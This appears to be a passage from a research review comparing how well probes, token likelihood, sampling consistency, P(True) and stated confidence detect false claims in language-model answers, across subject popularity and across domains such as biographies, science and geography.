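*SPANUQ* is the only study discussed here that reports an AUROC for each popularity band. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues trained a probe with about 25 million parameters on Qwen3-14B's hidden states. The probe finds spans, which are stretches of text that each express one claim. It then predicts each span's disagreement score without further sampling. In a biography of John Derek, for example, the probe gave an uncertainty of 0.89 to an invented birth date and 0.03 to correct facts about his career.

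To compute AUROC, the researchers counted a span as uncertain if its disagreement score was at least 0.5. They also reported mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted disagreement score and the one computed from the 20 samples.

| Monthly page views | Biographies | Spans | AUROC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 | 0.128 |
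| Under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 | 0.137 |

The AUROC barely changes across the bands. If about 30% of the spans in each band are uncertain and all spans are independent, the difference of 0.016 between the top and bottom bands has a standard error of roughly 0.011, so it could easily be chance. Spans from the same biography are related, which makes the true margin of error wider. Retraining the probe with different random seeds also changed its overall AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The mean absolute error shows a clearer trend and is 23% higher in the bottom band than in the top one. So the probe's scores may be further from the observed disagreement for obscure people while still putting the claims in nearly the right order.

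Two features of the study limit how far this result supports probes. The first is that the labels record whether other samples would contradict a claim, so the AUROC of 0.937 measures how well the probe predicts contradiction, and contradicted claims are not always false. Five annotators checked 2,000 spans against outside sources. Of the 291 spans with disagreement of at least 0.5, 77.7% were false, compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709. Because the second group is so much larger, it still contains about 147 of the 373 false spans, or 39%. Even a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would miss these errors, which the model mostly repeated, or at least did not contradict, when asked again.

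The annotation can't show whether such errors are more common for obscure people, because the annotators' spans came from the whole benchmark, where biographies make up only a tenth of the prompts. If models repeat more of their errors about obscure people, the probe's real ability to separate true from false claims could fall sharply while the AUROC in the table stayed the same.

The second limit is the choice of test biographies. Average disagreement in the test set was 0.29 for the most popular people and 0.31 for the least popular, compared with 0.16 and 0.48 in the training data. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues explain that they balanced the test set by uncertainty. This keeps a large difference in average confidence from being confused with a difference in ranking. But it also selects obscure people on whom the model was unusually consistent and famous people on whom it was unusually inconsistent.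 An ordinary sample of obscure people could give a higher or lower AUROC.

The study can't show whether other signals weaken more than the probe does as people become less well known. The researchers claim in the appendix that the probe substantially outperforms all baselines on the least popular people, but the table by popularity has figures only for the probe. The baselines appear only in results for the whole test set, where the consistency method SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for token entropy (a likelihood signal), 0.59 for a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and 0.53 for P(True). These comparisons are also uneven, because the consistency and stated-confidence methods gave one score to a whole answer. The researchers copied that score to every span in the answer, so these methods could not rank the claims within it.

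The order of the signals also changed when the researchers used the human judgments of truth. Before any filtering, 18.6% of spans were false. Discarding the fifth of spans that each signal rated most uncertain left these error rates:

| Signal | False spans among those kept |
|---|---|
| SPANUQ probe | 10.5% |
| Token entropy | 15.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 16.1% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 16.4% |
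| P(True) | 16.8% |

SelfCheckGPT was far better than token entropy at predicting disagreement between samples, but slightly worse at removing false claims. A consistency signal has an advantage when the labels themselves are based on consistency. A study that used such labels to compare signals across levels of subject popularity could reach the wrong conclusion about which signal was best for obscure subjects.

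### Consistency and stated confidence on two sets of subjects

Two other papers compare signals on FActScore and on PopQA, a question set often used to test models on less popular entities. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, tested three older models. They drew 100 entities from each set, asked for a paragraph about each PopQA entity instead of a short answer, and labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, ran a similar comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

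Each cell below gives the AUROC on FActScore, then on PopQA. The first study measures consistency as the share of ten answers that support the claim, and the second measures it with SelfCheckGPT. The last column is for the confidence the model stated after writing its answer.

| Study | Model | Consistency | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.62 |
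| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.64 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0.83, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.68, 0.66 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.67, 0.68 |

The studies' results conflict. With the older models, consistency scored six or seven points lower on PopQA each time, while stated confidence dropped by anywhere from almost nothing to more than twelve points. With the newer models, most scores were slightly higher on PopQA. Including the other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, 11 of their 12 AUROCs were higher on PopQA. If PopQA does contain rarer entities, these results don't support a general rule that signals rank claims less well when the subject is rare.

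The order of the three signals was more stable, staying the same across both datasets for every model in the table. This is some evidence that less popular subjects don't need a different signal.

When measured by PR-AUC, however, the ranking of signals did change between FActScore and PopQA. For GPT-4, consistency was better than P(True) at finding false claims on FActScore, with a PR-AUC of 0.71 against 0.63, but P(True) was slightly ahead on PopQA, at 0.59 against 0.57. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, P(True) was behind verbalized confidence on FActScore and ahead of it on PopQA. PR-AUC depends heavily on the claims with the lowest scores, so P(True) may have become relatively better at picking out a first batch of false claims, even where it was no better at ordering all the claims.

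There are also reasons to doubt that these comparisons are about popularity at all. Neither paper's main text reports how well known its sampled entities were, and FActScore already includes very obscure people. Jiang and colleagues dropped entities without a Wikipedia page or with a page shorter than 1,500 characters, because short pages cause true claims to be marked false. This sensibly protects the labels but removes many of the entities that matter most here. PopQA also covers a range of subjects, while FActScore covers only people, so the two datasets differ in subject as well as in any difference in popularity.

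How researchers build a signal seems to matter more than whether they test it on FActScore or PopQA. On Gemini's FActScore answers, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.62, while Zhao and colleagues' proposed method reached 0.86. Both start from ten sampled answers. The proposed method links each answer to the claims it supports, groups the resulting network into nested clusters, and treats a claim as uncertain if a random path through the network would rarely lead to it. No signal's AUROC differed by more than six points between FActScore and PopQA in that study.

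Consistency was the strongest of the three signals in Jiang and colleagues' study and the weakest in Zhao and colleagues' later one. The choice of claims could explain part of this difference. Jiang and colleagues scored claims collected from five different answers, while Zhao and colleagues scored only the claims in one main answer. A consistency signal easily flags a claim that appears in only one sample, so a pool with many such claims would make consistency look stronger.

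### Limits of sorting by popularity

None of these studies reports all four signals within popularity bands. *SPANUQ* reports one probe by band, with labels that record disagreement. The two papers that use PopQA compare consistency with stated confidence, but they don't divide entities by popularity, and neither tests a probe on FActScore or PopQA. *LUQ* divides people by popularity, but its main results give each biography a single score. So there is fairly good evidence that accuracy and average consistency fall for obscure people, but very little on whether some signals get worse at ranking claims faster than others do.

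If a study did report all four, developers could see how each signal performs on the obscure subjects their users ask about, which would be enough to choose one. To be convincing, the study would have to use the same claims for every signal, check them against sources independent of the model's own samples, and report how many prompts the model refused in each band. It would also need many obscure subjects, because a real difference of one or two points in AUROC would be hard to detect with the 64 biographies in *SPANUQ*'s lowest band.

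Such a study still couldn't show that obscurity itself causes a change in a signal. Obscure people have shorter reference pages, so more true claims about them get the wrong label. Models may also make different kinds of claims about them, with fewer awards and more guesses about education or nationality, and some kinds of claims are easier to rank than others. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing one kind of claim, such as birth years, for famous and obscure people whose birth years are all on record. But the two groups would still differ in era, country and the spelling of their names, any of which might affect token probabilities or a probe. Separating these influences takes an experiment that controls how familiar a name is and keeps the question the same.

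## Experiments on rare names and confident errors

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of a rare name from the effects of missing knowledge by supplying the facts, changing the name, or sorting errors by how the model produced them. Most of these experiments use short answers, often a single name or date, so their results may not fully apply to biographies.

### Rare names and token probability

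If likelihood reflects both the rarity of a name and doubt about the fact, it should still be lower for rare names when the prompt supplies the facts. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) gave models small sets of Wikidata facts, such as a person's birthplace and an award, and had them write each set up as a short paragraph. About two thirds of the 1,878 sets concerned long-tail entities, which had few recorded facts for their category and a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages tested.

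The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the negative average log-probability, so higher perplexity means a lower likelihood score. Each cell gives the average for long-tail entities, then for well-known ones.

| Model | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93, 59 | 222, 95 | 88, 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 134, 98 | 182, 102 | 100, 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 330, 397 | 611, 927 | 425, 1,068 |

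For Llama and Qwen, text about long-tail entities was less likely in all three languages, although the models had no facts to recall. This suggests that a rare name can lower a likelihood score by itself, but Gemma showed the opposite pattern in every language.

The perplexities are also suspiciously high. A perplexity of 93 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% per token, and a model writing from supplied facts normally assigns its own words much higher probabilities. The researchers may have scored the finished text without supplying those facts. If so, the long-tail scores also reflect the low probability the model assigns to facts it hadn't learned.

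In the same paper, Draetta and colleagues also computed the perplexity of names on their own. Names such as Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, generally had higher perplexity than names such as London. A name alone makes no claim, so uncertainty about a fact can't explain the difference. But in a biography, the prompt already contains the subject's name and the model can copy it, so rarity should mainly raise the perplexity of other names in the answer, such as those of a teacher, a spouse or a home village.

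Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, call the dependence of sequence probabilities on wording a major limitation.

### Too many flags on real biographies

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested token-probability scores on biographies in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They took the 157 biographies ChatGPT wrote for FActScore, excluding refusals, and split them into 18,785 short units, which they call entities although they include ordinary words as well as names. They used GPT-4o to transfer the human true-or-false labels from the atomic facts to the units, then checked the result. About 15% of the units were false.

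Seventeen other models then read the biographies and supplied token probabilities for five scores. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that gave the best balance between them (the highest F1):

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
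| SAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus (uses keywords and context) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

At its threshold, likelihood flagged about 11,600 of the 18,785 units, and roughly 9,500 of those were not false. Claim-conditioned probability in effect flagged everything. The choice of threshold exaggerates this overflagging, because flagging most of the text gives the best F1 when few units are false and the score only weakly separates true from false. But the AUROC of 0.57, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is also poor.

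Position within the sentence explains part of the problem. Errors were rare in the first six words of a sentence (9%) and common in the last six (36%), but the models grew more confident as the sentence went on. Some of the low confidence near the start probably reflects uncertainty about which claim to make next, a kind of uncertainty that claim-conditioned probability was designed to exclude.

Focus deals with some of these problems. It ignores function words, adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is in ordinary text, and passes uncertainty forward from earlier words to later ones that attend to them. But it still flagged many correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Its higher AUROC probably comes partly from scoring names above words like "is" and "to", which doesn't help a reader decide between two names.

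The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model, and larger models were rarely much better. However, all 17 models scored biographies that ChatGPT had written, and Llama might assign a low probability to a name that was familiar to ChatGPT. Yeh and colleagues also did not divide the biographies by the popularity of their subjects. Their results therefore show that likelihood flags many true details as errors, but not how many of those flags are due to rare names.

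### Errors made with near-certainty

A rare name can make a true claim look doubtful. In the opposite failure, the model gives a false claim a very high probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for such errors in answers to 22,267 short questions from PopQA and from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. They tested five base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the five assistants that developers made by training them further. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

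The assistants made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper gives 1,768 confident errors for the Qwen3-8B assistant in one place and 924 in another, but the increase is large with either figure.

Huang and colleagues examined 500 confident errors from each of two models and found where the first token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced.

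| Model | Questions | Median rank of right answer | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |

The right answer often ranked close behind the top answer on TriviaQA, but it was usually much further down on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. However, the two datasets also differ in style, and a rare name may rank low partly because its first token is unusual.

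Every error in the table has a probability of at least 0.95, so a likelihood signal gives all of them a near-certain score, whether the right answer ranks second or two-hundredth.

The ranks do affect the chance that resampling will produce the right answer. Suppose the first token of the wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for all other tokens. A token in 42nd place can then have a probability of at most 0.05/41, or 0.12%, because the 40 tokens ranked between it and the top token are at least as likely and share the same 0.05. Over ten samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is at most 1.2%. For a token in sixth place, the limit is about 10%.

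A consistency signal can still detect an error if the wrong answer changes when the model is sampled again. But at a common sampling temperature, Mistral repeated about 68% of its confident errors and Qwen about 72%. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, consistency had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. The paper doesn't split the repeated errors by question set, so they could be equally common for obscure and familiar subjects.

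Linear probes on the activations of three versions of Mistral-7B did better than likelihood or consistency, separating confident errors from confident correct answers with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.82. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because choosing only confident answers removes most of the variation that likelihood and consistency depend on.

### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected errors by whether the model repeated them, rather than by probability. They asked four models questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions, and drew 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, the error counted as self-consistent. They tested each signal separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied.

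Semantic entropy, a consistency signal, measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. The table's figures are averages over the four models and two question sets.

| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

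Semantic entropy did much worse on self-consistent errors because the researchers selected errors it could not detect. The other signals also did worse, by different amounts. Semantic entropy was the best untrained signal for varying errors in all eight comparisons, but P(True) beat it for self-consistent errors in seven.

The best untrained signal therefore depends on the mix of errors. AUROC for a mixture of two kinds of error is the weighted average of their AUROCs, if both are measured against the same correct answers. Based on the averages in the table, semantic entropy and P(True) have equal AUROC when about 32% of errors are self-consistent. If obscure subjects had a larger or smaller share of such errors than familiar ones, the better signal could differ between the two groups. Tan and colleagues did not sort their questions by popularity.

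Model size changed the mix of errors. In families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A consistency signal would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

Most of these errors were specific to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second probe, trained on another model's activations as it read the answer, raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

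### How models recognise names

Likelihood and consistency are weak signals for confident errors, so activations are worth examining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model's activations that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They questioned two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

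They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of input. Across all four categories, one feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the second to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A small change to a name could therefore change which feature was active while the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

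Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma assistant made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even one about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about a player who didn't exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name, and the model normally uses that attention to retrieve facts about it.

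This kind of recognition is useful for deciding whether to attempt a biography but, like a popularity score, it doesn't show a reader which claims about one person are true. Ferrando and colleagues also found a different feature, associated with text about undisclosed or uncertain information, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured it before the model answered, so it can't show which part of a long answer is false either.

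In the same experiment, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, even for unknown names. This is limited evidence for the prediction that stated confidence falls too little on obscure subjects, because a yes-or-no question about a name differs from a confidence rating for a claim.

### Errors that resemble recall

A model can recognise a name and still make errors about it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use Barack Obama as an example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that has often seen "Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly state that he studied there or wrongly state that he was born there, and the same association produces both answers. The model has no such association when it guesses that Brenda Johnston, an unfamiliar name, was born in Portland.

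To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers had two base models complete 12,293 short prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

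The mix of correct answers and errors varied greatly with a person's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among Llama's answers about the least popular people, 5% were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular people, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular.

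Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Consistency over five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
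| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal was far worse at detecting associated errors, and answer probability was no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. Refusal training gave a similar result. Llama, trained on unassociated errors, refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate for correct answers.

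The conclusion is a little too strong, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. The attention probe also shares a weakness with the labels, which the researchers created by interfering with attention.

In the last row of the table, page views alone reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, because most correct answers were about popular people and most of these errors were about obscure ones. Much of the best probe's 0.93 could therefore come from separating famous people from obscure ones. Page views were useless on associated errors, so popularity couldn't help the probes there. The probes' scores of 0.58 to 0.69 on those errors may be closer to how well they can rank answers about equally familiar people.

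### Are errors about familiar people harder to detect?

Combining the two kinds of error in the proportions found for each group gives an estimate of how well each signal works at that level of popularity. The estimate assumes that correct answers and each kind of error look the same at every level. In the least popular group, the expected AUROCs are 0.93 for the last-token probe, 0.86 for answer probability and 0.84 for consistency. In the most popular group, they fall to 0.86, 0.75 and 0.78. Answer probability is therefore expected to drop the most and fall below consistency for familiar people.

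The assumption about correct answers is doubtful, though, because more of the correct answers about obscure people may be lucky guesses or weak memories. That would lower the AUROC for obscure people, possibly below the AUROC for famous people. SPANUQ's probe was tested directly in popularity bands and performed almost the same in each, although its labels recorded disagreement between samples rather than truth.

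Assistants may also differ from the base models in this experiment. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA peaked for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month, well short of the most famous. Their base models rarely gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 or more, while their assistants often did so even for unfamiliar subjects. Further training may therefore have produced errors that likelihood can't detect for obscure subjects too. The evidence supports the limited idea that familiar subjects have a kind of error that is unusually hard to catch, though errors about them may not be harder to catch overall.

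Even if they are, answers about obscure people can remain much less reliable after filtering. Suppose a filter removes 90% of unassociated errors, 40% of associated errors and 10% of correct answers. Applied to 100 answers in each group, with the proportions that Cheang and colleagues found for Llama, it would give these results:

| Group | Wrong before filtering | Share of errors caught | Correct answers left | Errors left | Wrong after filtering |
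|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 48% | 75% | 46.8 | 11.8 | 20% |
| Least popular | 95% | 89% | 4.5 | 10.0 | 69% |

The filter catches a larger share of the errors about obscure people than about famous people, but most of the answers it lets through about obscure people are still wrong. Most of the answers it lets through about famous people are right, but 8.4 of the 11.8 remaining errors are associated errors, which the model produced in much the same way as its correct answers.

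These proportions could differ in long answers. Cheang and colleagues found that the activations for unassociated errors clustered, and they attribute this to the wording of the prompt, which dominates when the model has little information about the person. They used only four prompt templates. In a biography, different text comes before each claim, so guesses might not cluster as clearly and could be harder for a probe to detect than they were here.

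## Untrained signals compared across biographies, science, medicine and open topics

Most of the evidence comes from questions about people. Accuracy usually changes with the subject, which makes it hard to tell whether a signal has become worse or only the answers have. Bouchard and colleagues tested two datasets where accuracy was almost the same, with their five models averaging 72% true claims in biographies and 71% in answers about science and geography. All 14 claim-level signals they tested still had a lower average AUROC on science and geography than on biographies.

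### Biographies against elements, laws, nerves and mountains

The biographies came from 500 FActScore prompts. Another 400 prompts asked for facts about a chemical element, a scientific law, a nerve or a mountain, with 100 prompts for each category. For each prompt, every model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more samples. The researchers dropped subjective claims and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the rest against the subject's Wikipedia article.

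None of the signals needed training on labelled claims. Claim-response entailment measures consistency by averaging an inference model's estimates of the probability that each sampled response supports the claim. Closeness centrality uses a network that links claims to the sampled responses that support them, and gives high scores to claims that are close to everything else in it. For claim questioning, a language model turns the claim into a question, the tested model answers it several times, and the score falls if the answers contradict one another. For stated confidence, the tested model chooses one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)".

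These are the average AUROCs over the five models:

| Signal | Biographies | Science and geography | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.766 | 0.686 | −0.080 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.772 | 0.676 | −0.096 |
| PageRank | 0.736 | 0.684 | −0.052 |
| Claim questioning (non-contradiction) | 0.632 | 0.572 | −0.060 |
| Stated confidence | 0.640 | 0.620 | −0.020 |

Some signals lost more quality than others between biographies and science and geography. Entailment's lead over stated confidence fell by about half, from 0.126 on biographies to 0.066 on science and geography. To get that lead, entailment needs several extra answers to each prompt, though five worked nearly as well as ten, while stated confidence needs one short reply per claim.

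Results for individual models show that the fall had little to do with accuracy. Each cell gives the figure for biographies, then for science and geography.

| Model | Share of claims true | Entailment AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72%, 71% | 0.79, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 69% | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65%, 68% | 0.77, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.65 |
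| GPT-4o | 79%, 74% | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69%, 73% | 0.79, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.63 |

Llama 4 was more accurate on science and geography than on biographies, yet the AUROC of entailment fell by 12 points. GPT-4o had the largest fall in accuracy and the smallest fall in entailment AUROC. The pattern was similar for whole sentences. On average, 44% of sentences were true in biographies and 52% in the other answers, but the AUROC of sentence-level entailment fell from 0.69 in biographies to 0.62 in the others.

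### Which signals changed places

On biographies, claim questioning separated true from false claims better than stated confidence did for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.64 against 0.59) and marginally better for GPT-4o (0.62 against 0.61). On science and geography, stated confidence did better for all five models, by as much as eight points for GPT-4o.

Claim questioning is less reliable when a question has several right answers, which may happen more often in some subjects than others. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Questions about a chemical element's uses or a mountain's climbing routes could easily have the same problem.

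The top of the ranking changed little between subjects. Closeness centrality was slightly ahead of entailment on biographies and slightly behind it on science and geography, but entailment was within about 0.01 of the best AUROC for every model on both datasets. It also had the highest PR-AUC in all ten comparisons. Someone who chose among these signals by testing only on biographies would still have chosen well for the other subjects.

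Choosing a signal for whole answers, for example to decide which ones to withhold, is less simple. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each answer and measured how well that average correlated with the share of the answer's claims that were true. The mean correlations over the five models were:

| Signal, averaged over the answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
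| Claim-response entailment | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Claim-response non-contradiction | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Claim questioning (non-contradiction) | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Entailment and closeness centrality went from clearly the best of the four scores to clearly the worst. Both rate a claim lower when other samples don't mention it, whereas the non-contradiction scores fall only when a sample or a repeated answer contradicts it. This difference could explain why only the first two dropped sharply, though that is untested. A model that knows hundreds of facts about gold can write ten accurate answers that overlap very little, and average entailment would then be low because the answers cover different facts, even if few of them are wrong.

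Silence was still somewhat informative about individual claims. Entailment had a higher claim-level AUROC than non-contradiction for every model on science and geography, though its average lead shrank from 0.076 to 0.048.

The only likelihood signal in the study was the geometric mean of token probabilities across a whole answer. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.50 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.47 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was close to zero on both datasets.

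### Calibration and a threshold test

Entailment also lost its advantage in calibration. Its average calibration error rose from 0.12 on biographies to 0.16 on science and geography, while that of stated confidence was 0.16 on both. With Llama 4, stated confidence went from slightly worse calibrated than entailment to much better, as its error fell from 0.12 to 0.06 and entailment's rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

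Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on the other. Using Llama 4's claims, they found the threshold that best identified true claims, as measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), and applied it to both datasets.

| F1 on | Claim-response entailment | Closeness centrality | Claim questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, own threshold | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.814 |
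| Biographies, borrowed threshold | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.815 |
| Science and geography, own threshold | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Science and geography, borrowed threshold | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.844 |

They conclude that users can tune a threshold in one domain and apply it in another with little loss. But a rule that accepts every claim does almost as well. It has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of claims that are true, *p*, so

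F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

Given Llama 4's accuracies of 0.686 and 0.734, a rule that accepts every claim scores 0.814 on biographies and 0.847 on science and geography. No signal beat 0.847 on science and geography, even with a threshold chosen for that dataset. On biographies, entailment with the borrowed threshold scored slightly below the accept-everything rule. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a useful threshold would transfer. A better test would fix the share of false claims a user will tolerate and measure how much that share changed on the new subject.

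### Open topics and questions from real users

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* covers a wider range of subjects and tests older, mostly smaller models. Its three datasets are Bios, which consists of 500 people from FActScore; 1,140 LongFact questions on 38 topics; and WildHallu, which consists of 7,917 entities taken from a million conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google Search results.

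The researchers measured consistency as the share of 20 samples that supported each claim. They compared it with P(True) and with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. The P(True) results shown here are for the version that gives the model the claim's context. Each cell lists the AUROCs for Bios, LongFact and WildHallu, in that order. The comparison by model size did not include P(True).

| Model | Consistency | P(True) with context | Rating from 0 to 10 |
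|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83, 0.77, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.84 | 0.71, 0.67, 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.68, 0.68 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.84, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.63, 0.70 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.80, 0.76, 0.78 | – | 0.71, 0.73, 0.73 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.82, 0.78, 0.82 | – | 0.69, 0.71, 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.83, 0.74, 0.78 | – | 0.73, 0.74, 0.81 |
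| Qwen2 72B | 0.83, 0.77, 0.78 | – | 0.72, 0.77, 0.79 |

Consistency was clearly the best of these signals on Bios for every model. Among the small models, the change from Bios to WildHallu was clearest for Llama 3 8B. On a scale where 100 is perfect, consistency scored 83.1 and P(True) 74.5 on Bios, but consistency scored 82.0 and P(True) 83.5 on WildHallu. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, consistency's lead shrank to less than two points on WildHallu.

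The larger models' results are stronger evidence that the order of the two signals can change between datasets. On Bios, consistency had a higher AUROC than ratings for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, by 9 and 12 points respectively. Ratings were ahead by 3 and 1.5 points on WildHallu, and by only half a point on LongFact.

On average across all seven models, consistency fell 4.7 points from Bios to LongFact, while ratings rose 1.1. From Bios to WildHallu, consistency fell 2.2 points and ratings rose 6.2. This agrees with Bouchard and colleagues' finding that stated confidence holds up better outside biographies, but only *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* finds that it can overtake consistency. Bouchard and colleagues' six-phrase scale may partly explain the difference, because it can't rank claims that receive the same phrase.

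A user can also combine signals. For Llama 3 8B, a weighted average of consistency and ratings had an AUROC of 0.84 on Bios, 0.80 on LongFact and 0.87 on WildHallu. It beat consistency alone by 1.3, 2.6 and 5.0 points respectively, with the largest gain on WildHallu, where ratings were most competitive. The researchers tuned the weight on separate validation data, so a user moving to an unlabelled subject would have to guess the weight or keep the old one.

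### Better calibration without better ranking

Llama 3 8B's ratings had a calibration error of 26.8% on Bios and 3.5% on LongFact, but their AUROC was also lower on LongFact, at 0.67 compared with 0.71 on Bios. The LongFact ratings matched the overall share of true claims much more closely, but separated true claims from false ones less well.

A rise in accuracy can produce this result. We can estimate accuracy on LongFact from the paper's Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each confidence and the correct label of 1 or 0. If every claim gets a confidence equal to the share of true claims, *p*, the Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). Llama's ratings on LongFact were well calibrated but only weakly separated true claims from false ones, so their Brier score should be close to that value. Their score of 0.120 implies that about 85% of the claims were true, compared with 47.5%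 on Bios. Ratings that are high for almost every claim fit 85% accuracy much better than 47.5%.

WildHallu allows a more direct comparison because the paper gives accuracy for three models on both WildHallu and Bios. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. So if the confidence ratings on Bios were too high throughout, their average equals accuracy plus calibration error. For WildHallu, the same sum is an upper limit on the average rating.

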